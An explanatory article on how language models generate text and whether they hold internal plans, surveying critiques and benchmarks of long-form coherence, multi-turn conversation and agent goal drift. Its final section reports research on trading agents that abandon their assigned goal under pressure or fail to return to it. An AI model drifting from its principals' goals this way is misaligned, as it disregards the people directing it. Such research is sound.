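# Why language models lose the thread of long arguments, and whether they hold an internal plan

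## How does a language model write, and where could it keep a plan?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Long texts written by these programs have often wandered off their subject, repeated themselves or contradicted something a few pages back. Critics argued that this happens because a program that only ever picks the next word has no internal representation of what it is trying to say. Their argument involves three separate questions: whether the text stays on course, whether the program holds a plan for what it has still to write and uses it, and whether such a plan, if it exists, amounts to an intention to say something. Evidence on one question doesn't settle the others, and judging that evidence requires knowing roughly how the program works.

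### One token at a time

A language model writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, stresses that the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position and never chooses among whole sentences. These scores are its only output. Scoring every possible continuation would be infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10<sup>94</sup> ways to fill the next twenty positions.

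Take the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", adapted from the experiments of Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Say the text has got as far as "is", and count each word as one token. Suppose the only serious candidates for the next token are "an" with a score of 2.5, "a" with 1.35, "the" with 1.0 and "not" with −1.0. (The scores come from a toy example of Hydari and Iqbal's, where the candidates are the possible moves of a customer-service agent.) A formula called softmax turns scores into probabilities:

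$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of candidate $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. At $T = 1$, "an" gets a probability of 63.7%, "a" 20.2%, "the" 14.2% and "not" 1.9%.

Decoding then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Under sampling, "a" would come up about one time in five. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "an" to 87%, and raising the temperature to 2 reduces it to 45%.

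Suppose the draw gives "an". The program appends it to the text and runs the model again. Now "accountant" is probably the top prediction; the program appends that too, runs the model again, and gets a full stop. This loop, called autoregressive generation, never goes back to revise earlier text. If the draw had given "a", every later prediction would have been based on text containing "a", and the sentence would probably have ended in "bookkeeper". The systems in wide use mostly write one token at a time like this, but some models, such as the text-diffusion model in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), refine a whole block of tokens over several rounds.

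The word "an" in the example is hard to explain because it is correct only if the next word begins with a vowel sound, and that word has not been written yet. A person writing the sentence already has "accountant" in mind. If the model has anything comparable when it scores "an", that information must be stored somewhere.

### Inside a single step

A language model turns text into scores for the next token by passing it through a stack of layers, typically dozens, in a design called the transformer. At every token position the model computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer updates it. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, the list at the first layer encodes little more than which token is at that position, and by the last layer, one multiplication by a fixed matrix turns it into scores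 for the next token.

The middle layers are more interesting for the question of plans, because they can carry things that appear in neither the input nor the output. The Anthropic researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. As it counted to five, its hidden states carried concepts such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". Their instrument is rough and detects only concepts that fit in a single vocabulary token, so it presumably misses a good deal.

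Layers also use attention to move information between positions. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. At the current position, a layer computes a list of numbers called a query. For each position it can draw on, it has two more lists, a key and a value. It multiplies the query with each key to get a matching score, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the context is "refund order please", and the last position puts 31% of its weight on "refund", 44% on "order" and 25% on itself. A real model runs many such operations in parallel in every layer.

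So at the word "is", attention can bring together "handles", "financial" and "records", and later layers can process the combination. Hanna and Ameisen looked for this in Qwen-3 14B, an open model from Alibaba. Components representing "accountant" were already active at "is", before the model had written "an" or "accountant", and they raised the score of "an". When the researchers set such components to zero, the correct "an" became less likely. This plan covers only one word, but it is present in the hidden states and affects what the model writes before that word.

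### What later tokens can reach

Each step of the loop can draw on more than the words so far. The software keeps the keys and values of all earlier positions in memory, in the key-value cache, and every new token can attend to them. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, compares this to working memory. If a plan forms at token 50, the model can use it at token 51 or token 5,000, even if no word of the plan has appeared in the text, as long as token 50 is still within the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the cache takes up about 136 kilobytes per token, whereas a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits.

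Calling this memory is somewhat misleading, because the text and the weights (the numbers fixed by training) completely determine the hidden states. An engineer can delete the cache and rebuild it from the text, and under greedy decoding the model will go on to write the same tokens. So, apart from small numerical differences, two runs with the same text so far also have the same internal plan, if they have one. A person can silently pick a random number and reveal it ten minutes later, but a standard model can't quite do this, because randomness enters only through the tokens it writes.

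Depth imposes a tighter restriction. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) states that when the model computes layer $\ell$ at position $t$, it can reach earlier states only at positions $t' < t$ and layers $\ell' < \ell$. Suppose a model has 40 layers and "accountant" first takes shape at layer 25. At later tokens, only layers 26 to 40 can read it. If layer 30 at some later token builds on it, only layers 31 and up can use the result. Each further round of work has to happen at a higher layer, so there can be at most fifteen rounds, no matter how many tokens the model processes. The output of the top layer does not enter the cache.

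Information from the upper layers can return to the bottom of the stack only through the emitted token, which carries 17 bits. The model has to recompute anything else the lower layers need, or do without it. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues on two-step questions, where the model must find one fact and use it to look up another. Sometimes the model failed because the first fact emerged in a late layer, with too few layers left to look up the second. Copying the late state back into an earlier layer fixed up to 66% of those failures.

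Tirosh and colleagues also tested the limit with a task much like following a shuffle of five cups. A two-layer transformer had to name the final arrangement after a series of shuffles. Even with eight times the normal training, it succeeded only up to six shuffles, and from twelve on it was guessing. The researchers then added a channel that fed a summary of the top layer's output back into the bottom layer along with the next token. The best two-layer version solved every length it had trained on, up to sixteen shuffles, and got 96% right at thirty-two. These are toy models, but theory predicts the same failure for any fixed number of layers once the sequence is long enough.

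*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) examines how much computation fits into one step of a real model. It measures the longest chain of elementary operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can run without passing through readable text. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model analysed to 11,662 for the largest. Text length has little effect, accounting for only 340 of the 11,662 operations even when the context window is full.

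This restriction mostly limits a model's ability to work out a plan, and much less its ability to keep one. A plan that a middle layer has already formed stays readable for as long as it is in the context window. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a result from complexity theory that, under widely held conjectures, shallow computations cannot solve a general class of planning problems in which each step changes the situation for the next. They suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in one pass. But the result applies to problems that grow without limit, so it doesn't establish how elaborate a plan an actual model can work out in its layers.

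Chain of thought is the usual way around this. The model writes out its reasoning before or during the answer, and each written step goes back in at the bottom layer and passes through the full stack. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing down the working for a hard maths problem. The drawback is that everything carried forward this way has to fit into tokens.

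Newer designs loosen the restriction somewhat. OpenAI's Astra model runs part of its stack in a loop, a method called recurrent depth, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*. Looping adds computation before each token, much as extra layers would. It also opens a way back down the stack, but only if early passes at a new token can read what late passes cached at previous tokens. The overall change seems modest so far. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that depth per token in open models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

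### Three places for a plan

A language model could keep a plan in the visible text, in its stored hidden states or in its weights. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) similarly sorts the memory of AI systems into tokens, hidden states and parameters (weights).

A model can write its plan into the text, as an outline or a chain of thought that settles the order of the argument. Every layer can then use the plan, starting with the first, and a human can read it too. The plan lasts as long as it stays in the context window, though the model can still fail to follow it.

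An internal plan is a representation, held in the hidden states, of something the model will write later. It must also cause the model to write that thing and shape the words in between, since under a looser definition almost anything would count. A representation of "accountant" at the word "is" qualifies because it leads the model to write "an" as well as "accountant". Such a plan ordinarily disappears when the conversation ends. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, classes cached states as memory for a session, whereas changes to the weights carry over from one session to the next.

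Training sets the model's weights. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of mostly human text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The model always predicts from the correct preceding words, a practice called teacher forcing. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces whole answers or carries out whole tasks, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists both as part of that model's development.

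A model's weights ordinarily don't change while it writes, so they can't contain the plan of the particular essay it is writing. They contain habits that apply to every essay, such as putting the introduction before the argument, following "on the one hand" with "on the other hand", and starting to sum up in the last paragraph. These habits could make a text look planned from start to finish even if the model never represented the ending before reaching it.

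The finished text is therefore weak evidence about plans. A model might write "an accountant" correctly because it had written the answer earlier in its chain of thought, because "accountant" was already active in its hidden states, or because its weights favour "an" after phrases of that sort. The sentence would look the same in all three cases. To distinguish the last two, researchers have to alter what they find in the hidden states and check whether the article changes as well.

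## What did early critics claim?

The complaint spread with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI described in May 2020. It could write short news articles that readers struggled to tell from human ones. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, its developers Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) rated the writing highly overall, but found that GPT-3 sometimes repeated itself, contradicted itself, included sentences or paragraphs that didn't follow from the text before them, and began to lose coherence in long enough passages. They didn't report how often these problems occurred.

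"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, discussed the model's limits but did not attribute its losing the thread to a lack of planning. One limit was the training objective, which gives every token equal weight whether or not anything important depends on it. The paper also suggested that a useful assistant might have to take actions towards a goal, whereas GPT-3 only made predictions. Its proposals included learning the objective from people and training with reinforcement learning, and AI companies have since adopted both.

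### "No point to make"

Commentators were quicker to say what was missing inside the model, and had been since GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2. For *The Next Word*, a *New Yorker* article, Seabrook (2019) had OpenAI train GPT-2 further on the magazine's nonfiction, then gave it the opening of a 1950 profile of Ernest Hemingway. GPT-2 continued in the magazine's voice, describing a puddle of red gravy in the front yard, and after three or four more rounds the text had drifted far from Hemingway. Seabrook concluded that the machine "can't sustain a thought" and that its only goal was to predict the next word. The psychologist Steven Pinker told him that real speech starts with a meaning and an intention to communicate it, which the speaker then puts into words.

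Sorber (2021), the technology chief of a machine-learning company, wrote in *How to get AI to sound less drunk* that GPT-3 "cannot make its point because it has no point to make". Sorber added that GPT-3 couldn't argue for a point even if someone supplied one, such as the need to raise sales by 15%. The article blamed the transformer, describing it as good at free association and bad at reasoning, and concluded that AI needed a new architecture.

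Part of that diagnosis was wrong. Sorber wrote that each new sentence from GPT-3 builds on the last few, but GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, which is enough for a whole newspaper column. When GPT-3 lost its thread halfway down a column, it could still attend to the beginning.

People on internet forums made the same argument with a story about identical brothers. The first brother reads a scrap of text and guesses the next word, the second reads the scrap with that word added and guesses the next, and so on. In the story, the text sometimes derails because no brother can tell the next what he had in mind. This describes autoregressive generation fairly well, but it underplays the fact that the brothers are identical, which lets each one work out what his predecessor was thinking from the text and the added word. A transformer doesn't even need to redo that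 work, because its key-value cache keeps intermediate results from earlier steps.

### What Marcus and Davis tested

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both of New York University, tested GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). In one test, they gave it the start of a story in which someone at a party stirs sour lemonade with a cigarette, which turns out to be a bad idea. GPT-3 continued that the cigarette kept falling on the floor, and that this was when "he" decided to start the Cremation Association of North America. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more".

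Most of their published examples are about common sense, though, and hardly involve a lost thread. Two of the stories are silly but stay on their subject. In one, a lawyer with stained trousers goes to court in a bathing suit. In the other, the host of a dinner party saws a door in half to get a wide table through the doorway.

Marcus and Davis also published the full list of tests, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which is more informative than the article. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the prompts to be hard and had dropped any that a game running on GPT-3 handled well. They ran most prompts twice, once with greedy decoding and once with sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The cremation ending came from sampling. They marked the greedy output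 for the same lemonade prompt as a success. In it, a cigarette butt is stuck in the glass and a straw breaks when the narrator tries to fish it out.

These two runs are a problem for anyone who infers the model's internal state from its output. The text determines the hidden states, so at the end of the prompt GPT-3 had the same internal state in both runs, including any representation of the story. Yet one continuation stayed on the subject of lemonade and the other ended up on the funeral business.

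GPT-3 also lost the thread under greedy decoding, so bad luck in sampling isn't the whole explanation. In another prompt, someone goes to the garage for flour to bake bread and finds a long-lost hat on top of the sack. GPT-3 had the character put on the hat, return to the kitchen and discover that there were no eggs, without ever getting back to the flour.

### A poem that ends backwards

By 2023 some of the criticism was specifically about planning. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, describes tests of an early version of GPT-4. Its assessment was favorable overall, but one section covered the model's lack of planning in text generation. GPT-4 did well with local constraints, such as rhyme or a fixed first letter for each line. It had more trouble with global constraints, which connect distant parts of a text.

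One task was to write a short poem whose last sentence reverses the word order of the first and is still grammatical. GPT-4 opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and closed with "Crowd the across voice his heard I".

To solve this, a writer has to choose the first sentence with the last one in mind. "Dogs chase cats" would work as a first sentence, but most ordinary sentences wouldn't. Because GPT-4 couldn't go back and change its opening, Bubeck and colleagues also suggested that it write a draft first, but this didn't help. They attributed the failure to next-word prediction, which they described as a local and greedy process without a global understanding of the task.

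One poem is too little evidence for that conclusion. The prompt's example of a reversed sentence was ungrammatical, and GPT-4 may have imitated it. GPT-4 also failed when it had room for a draft, where it could have tried several openings and discarded the bad ones, so the ban on revising doesn't explain the failure. It seems more likely that GPT-4 didn't understand what the task required.

### Four claims in one

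These critics were making up to four claims at once:

- The output drifts, whether from its topic, its point or its established facts.
- The architecture cannot plan. No transformer that writes one token at a time could do it, however people train it.
- The hidden states contain no representation of the message.
- The model has no intention to communicate anything.

The first claim, that the model drifts, was true of GPT-3, as anyone could check by reading its output. Drift is some evidence for the other three claims, because one would expect it if they were true. But it has other possible causes, so it does not prove any of them.

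GPT-3's output can't show that no transformer can plan, because the fault might lie in GPT-3's size or, as Brown and colleagues suspected, in its training. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a reply to Marcus, similarly argues that the reasoning failures of existing GPT models are hardly strong evidence about how well a brain-sized one could reason. A single transformer that plans would refute the claim that the architecture can't, while a mathematical proof could establish it. The limits on depth per token are a step toward such a proof.

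At least some of the drift went away without a new architecture. *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024) compares synopses written by three models, all transformers that write one token at a time. About a third of the synopses by BART, a small model from 2019, contradicted themselves. In one, a character's father dies in a car accident and later gets married. The figure was 5% for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o had no contradictions. The synopses were very short, so the comparison doesn't show whether models of this design can keep a long argument coherent.

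A model could have a representation of its message and still stray from it, because it loses track of the message over a long stretch or because one unlucky token sends the text elsewhere. It could also stay on course by habit, without such a representation. So the evidence has to come from the hidden states. Researchers can train a probe, a small model that tries to predict from these states what the language model will write later. They can then alter the hidden state, as with "accountant", to check that the language model uses what the probe found.

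Drift has even less to do with whether a model has intentions. Sorber's drunk can't make a point either, but drunk people still have intentions. Fluent text doesn't prove intention either. Seabrook showed people a passage that began in Pinker's words and continued in GPT-2's, and asked them where the change came. Almost everyone got it wrong, including OpenAI's research director. The Conversation's *AI called GPT-3 can now write like a human* suggests that readers are so used to making connections that they find meaning nobody intended. Whether a model has intentions depends partly on what an intention is, which is also at issue in the argument over whether language models are "stochastic parrots". Experiments can help by showing whether a model has anything that functions as an intention, such as a plan that guides its words.

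### Early replies

One reply was that GPT-3 was trained to predict how a text continues, not to write well. Because people who write on the internet are often ignorant or confused, a good predictor has to reproduce their mistakes. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, concluded that testing a model with prompts vastly underestimates what it can do. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-3 with a prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either the extra size had added almost nothing, or the prompts weren't bringing out what GPT-3 could do. nost was not an enthusiast for larger models, and expected them to be "highly impactful, but banal".

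Marcus and Davis anticipated this reply. In one of their tests, GPT-3 treated a teaspoon of grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice as deadly, but when they rewrote the story as a multiple-choice question, it correctly called the mixture safe. They answered that nobody knows in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3, but only weak evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

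Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, gave a more ambitious reply in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He argued that predicting text well requires some idea of who is writing and what they are trying to do. To continue a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient", for example, a model has to work out what else a person with that belief would say, although hardly anyone in the training data holds it.

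Andreas demonstrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one consistent set of statements, some believe a second set that conflicts with the first, and the rest believe both. Each unsigned article contains ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small neural network, of an older design than the transformer, to predict the text of 10,000 such articles. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, 64% of the articles the network generated kept to one of the two consistent sets. A probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average hidden state for the first type of author, its articles matched that type 89% of the time.

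Andreas cites a similar result with real text, a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single number in the model's hidden state tracked whether a review was favourable, and they could make the model write praise or complaints by fixing that number at its highest or lowest value.

So even early models could represent and use part of what an author wants to communicate. This is less than an internal plan, because knowing that a reviewer hates the trousers narrows down what the seventh sentence might say but doesn't determine it. The order of events may also differ from a person's. A human reviewer usually dislikes the trousers before writing. As Andreas points out, the model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and each word it draws adds information about the author. It might draw "disappointing" by chance and from then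 on write as someone who was disappointed.

Andreas also agreed with the critics on some points. A later version of GPT-3 wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then that she had always made it for them as a child. Andreas saw such contradictions as failures to model an author with coherent beliefs. Andreas doubted, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues later did, that a fixed number of layers is enough for planning in general.

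The critics' picture of human writing was a bit idealised. People can also speak or write fluently with no point in mind, as in small talk, or in an exam answer by a student who knows which terms go together but not what they mean. Even writers who have a point often work it out as they write. Seabrook describes a 1981 study in which Linda Flower and John Hayes had people speak their thoughts aloud while composing. The writers planned, wrote and revised all at once, and what they discovered along the way kept disrupting their plans.

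## How often do current models lose the thread?

Marcus and Davis judged GPT-3 by reading its continuations one at a time. Researchers now collect thousands of outputs and usually have a second language model judge them. In stories, they mostly count contradictions. In conversations, they check whether the model still does what the user asked for. With agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, usually with tools), they check whether the model still pursues its original goal. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The results also go out of date quickly, and most of the models below came out in 2024 or 2025 and have newer successors.

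### Contradictions in long stories

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models and writing systems 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts supplied only a plot idea, while others supplied an opening, an outline, or a beginning and an ending to connect.

The researchers looked for 19 types of error in five categories: timeline and plot, characters, the rules of the story's world, factual details, and narrative style. In one example, a hospital receptionist reads the name Michael Johnson in a patient's file and then Robert Wilson on the same patient's identity card. Most of the 19 types are slips like this, and only a few, such as abandoned plot elements, concern the story's direction.

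Nobody could read that many stories, so OpenAI's o4-mini did the checking. It picked out passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs, and had to quote both sides of every contradiction it reported. The score is the number of errors per 10,000 words:

$$\text{error density} = \frac{e}{w/10{,}000}$$

Here $e$ is the number of errors in a story and $w$ its length in words. A 9,000-word story with one contradiction scores 1.11. A model's overall score is the average over all its stories.

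| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length (words) | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.541 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| Grok 4 | 0.670 | 2,765 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.300 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
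| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 did best by a wide margin, with about one reported contradiction in every eleven stories. GPT-4o had as few per story, but its stories were only a seventh as long. The test predates GPT-6 Astra and the other models now in use.

Li and colleagues tested the checker on 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors. It found 550 of them, while two professional web novelists found 171. Since the checker missed almost half the planted errors, the true error rates could be about twice as high as the table suggests. But it also reported around 70 errors that matched none of the planted ones. That is about one for every three stories, which is more than the total it reported per story for GPT-5. Some of those 70 may have been real mistakes, but it's hard to know how many of GPT-5's few reported errors are genuine. The ranking is probably more reliable than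 the absolute numbers.

Errors rose roughly in proportion to the length of the story. This is better than it may sound, because the number of pairs of facts that could clash grows with the square of the length, and errors should also rise faster than length if one mistake usually led to more. These models seem to make mistakes at a fairly steady rate and then carry on with the story.

The contradictions are often far from the statements they contradict. For errors in dates or times, the original statement came on average 23% of the way through the story and the conflicting one 49% of the way through. In a 9,000-word story, that is a gap of more than 2,000 words. This is well within these models' context windows, so, as with GPT-3's newspaper columns, the model made the mistake even though it could attend to the earlier passage.

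### Stopping short, and staying on theme

Some models fail at long texts in a simpler way, by ending them too soon. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked models for documents of 5 to 500 sections and ran each prompt five times. For a 100-section story that should have totalled about 20,000 words, GPT-4o mini wrote 959 words on average, DeepSeek-R1 1,198 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 176. LongWriter-8B, a small model trained for long output, averaged 6,320 words, but the standard deviation across its five attempts was 45% of the mean, a variation the researchers call length volatility.

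Every model failed when the prompt asked for more than 50 sections. Some stopped early with a polite closing line, and others wrote the first few sections and then jumped to the last. A model's output length can also be consistent because it fails the same way each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's length varied by only 2% because it wrote two sections every time and stopped.

Much of this seems to come from stopping early, since the models could write more when they were prevented from ending. He et al. changed the decoding step for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, so that it could not pick the end-of-text token before reaching the final section. Once a section was long enough, they also raised the score of the next section's heading. On the 100-section story, the model's average output rose from 445 words to 15,651, and a judge model rated the quality the same as before.

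The models in this test are old. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 9,000 words when Li and colleagues asked for 8,000 to 10,000, so newer models can at least reach that length. Li and colleagues didn't ask for anything longer, so their results don't show whether these models could manage 100 sections.

A different failure is wandering off the subject altogether, as GPT-2 did with Hemingway. Cavazza (2025) tested for this in *Large Language Models Preserve Semantic Isotopies in Story Continuations*, using a concept from linguistics called an isotopy. This is a thread of related words that holds a text together, such as "canvas", "paints", "landscape" and "gallery" in a story about someone taking up painting. Five open models, with 3 to 27 billion weights, each continued 10,000 story openings of about 45 words. Cavazza then used GPT-4o to look for the main thread in each complete story.

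The threads ran through nearly the whole text, and they covered the model's continuation about as well as the original opening. All five models, including the smallest, did about equally well. But the continuations averaged 134 words, shorter than the stretch over which GPT-2 lost the thread in the Hemingway example. GPT-4o was also told to find a thread running through the finished text, and a reader who is looking for one can usually find it. The result suggests that even small models now keep to a theme for a paragraph or two, but it provides very little evidence about whether they can do so for ten pages.

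### Essays are a gap in the evidence

Few studies test whether a long essay sticks to its thesis. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only fiction and that academic and technical writing have their own conventions. This gap matters because the critics complained that models can't make a point, and a story doesn't have to make one.

The closest evidence comes from a study of how similar models' arguments are. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, collected 1,487 human contributions to debates in the *New York Times* and the *Boston Review*, and had five recent models write over 23,000 essays on the same questions. The median length was 352 words for the *Times* pieces and 1,150 for the *Boston Review* pieces. In the *Times* debates, 65% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3% of the models'. When asked whether Americans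 are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and dropping the neurotic pursuit of sterility, while only two of nine human writers argued anything similar.

Kim and colleagues did not check whether essays contradicted themselves or strayed from their thesis, but some of the habits they found could make the models' essays look more consistent. The models tended to open with a direct claim and move quickly to proposals. They went from supporting a claim to making a proposal more than twice as often as humans did. This habit can bring an essay to a fitting end without any plan. The models also took a strong stance less often, in 63% of essays on yes-or-no questions compared with 76% for humans. A hedged thesis is easier to stay consistent with because fewer later statements can conflict with it.

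### The same task, all at once or in pieces

Researchers can test this more cleanly in conversations, because they can keep the task the same and change only how the model receives it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from standard tests and split each into pieces. One is a school maths problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the remaining facts one message at a time, ending with the melting. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will probably say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

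Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The tasks were writing code, querying a database, calling software tools, solving maths problems, describing a table and summarising documents. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces than when it came all at once. The best models' scores fell by about the same percentage as the small models' scores, and the two reasoning models did no better than the rest.

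Splitting an instruction also means rewording it, which could itself lower scores. To check, the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list. Models then scored 95% as well as with the original wording, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several messages. Two messages were enough to cause the loss in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the only models tested on this point.

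Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each format, which let the researchers separate ability from luck. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly what the model achieves when things go well, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instruction came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. For a typical instruction, a good run and a bad run were 50 points apart on a scale of 100. So the models could often still do the task, but they rarely recovered from a wrong turn early in the conversation.

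Making decoding less random didn't eliminate the problem. With the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user, a gap of about 30 points remained. Even at that setting, there are small numerical differences between runs, and if one changes a word early in a conversation, the runs can diverge further from there.

Adding a final message that repeated every piece of the instruction recovered about half of the lost score. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with the full instruction, 59.1 with the pieces, and 76.6 with the pieces and the final recap. For GPT-4o-mini, the three figures were 86.8, 50.4 and 66.5. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message is more realistic, because users don't know which message will be their last, but it raised GPT-4o's score only to 65.3.

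GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the same list of pieces as the first and only message. With the recap, which contains practically the same information, it scored 14 points lower. The difference must come from the conversation before the recap, including the model's own premature answers. Laban and colleagues found that models rely too much on these answers, which is one cause of drift.

### Newer models in conversation

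Later tests have still found losses, though smaller ones. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) makes the same comparison on five models. Splitting the instruction lowered the score of Luna, a recent OpenAI model, by 14 points out of 100, compared with 19 for GPT-4o and 22 for a Qwen model.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions instead of a simulated user. GPT-5 fell from 75 points on a patient's first question to 59 by the third, and Claude Haiku fell from 72 to 47. This comparison is weaker than the one in the split-instruction experiments because a patient's third question is different from the first and may be harder. Some of the drop may therefore not come from losing the thread.

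In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) repeated the split-instruction experiment with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before answering. They split 750 questions that require combining several facts, such as who directed a film that starred a certain actor. Ten models answered the questions with seven retrieval methods and without retrieval. With retrieval, the average loss was 11.7%.

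Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored only 0.7 points out of 100 lower in conversations than on single messages, though its runs became almost twice as variable. The top scorer, OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, lost 5.4 points. Handling conversations well is evidently a separate skill from answering single questions well, and at least one model largely has it.

The rewording also mattered much more than in the earlier experiment. Without retrieval, the models lost 4.0 points, 2.5 of them even when the pieces were all in one message. With retrieval, rewording often led the search to different documents. The conversation itself also lowered scores. Even when the system found all the necessary documents either way, answers scored 11.6 points lower when the question came in pieces.

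Recapping worked better here than with GPT-4o. It fully restored performance for the retrieval methods that first have a model extract names or keywords from the question, and partly restored it for the others. As in the original experiment, the models' best runs got only slightly worse. Aptitude fell by 1.9 points, while unreliability rose by 47%.

### Agents and their goals

For an agent, losing the thread means no longer pursuing its assigned goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a stock-trading simulation. An agent manages a portfolio over many quarters under a standing instruction either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. The simulation makes the two goals incompatible, and news and messages from stakeholders keep pushing the agent towards the one it wasn't assigned. In contexts of more than 100,000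 tokens, every agent tended to drift more when the task was long, required adapting to events and involved such pressure.

Newer models resist the pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation again with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They measured drift at each step by where the money was:

$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

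$B_{\text{goal}}$ is the amount invested in stocks that serve the assigned goal, and $B_{\text{other}}$ is the amount invested in stocks that serve the competing goal. An agent scores 0 if all its money is in the right stocks and 1 if it is all in the wrong ones. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations.

Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had each of the other models continue from its transcript. The instruction to maximise profit was still there, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept moving money in the wrong direction. With reasoning turned on, Gemini and Claude typically seemed to recognise the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. All the models continued from the same transcript, so a different one might have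 produced a different ranking.

Some of the drift is less serious than the scores make it look. In a variant where the goal changes partway through, several models put all new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the ones they already held. That counts as drift because the instructions told them to use the whole budget. GPT-5-mini also fell short of a perfect score when the instructions were less explicit, and a human fund manager might have read them the same way.

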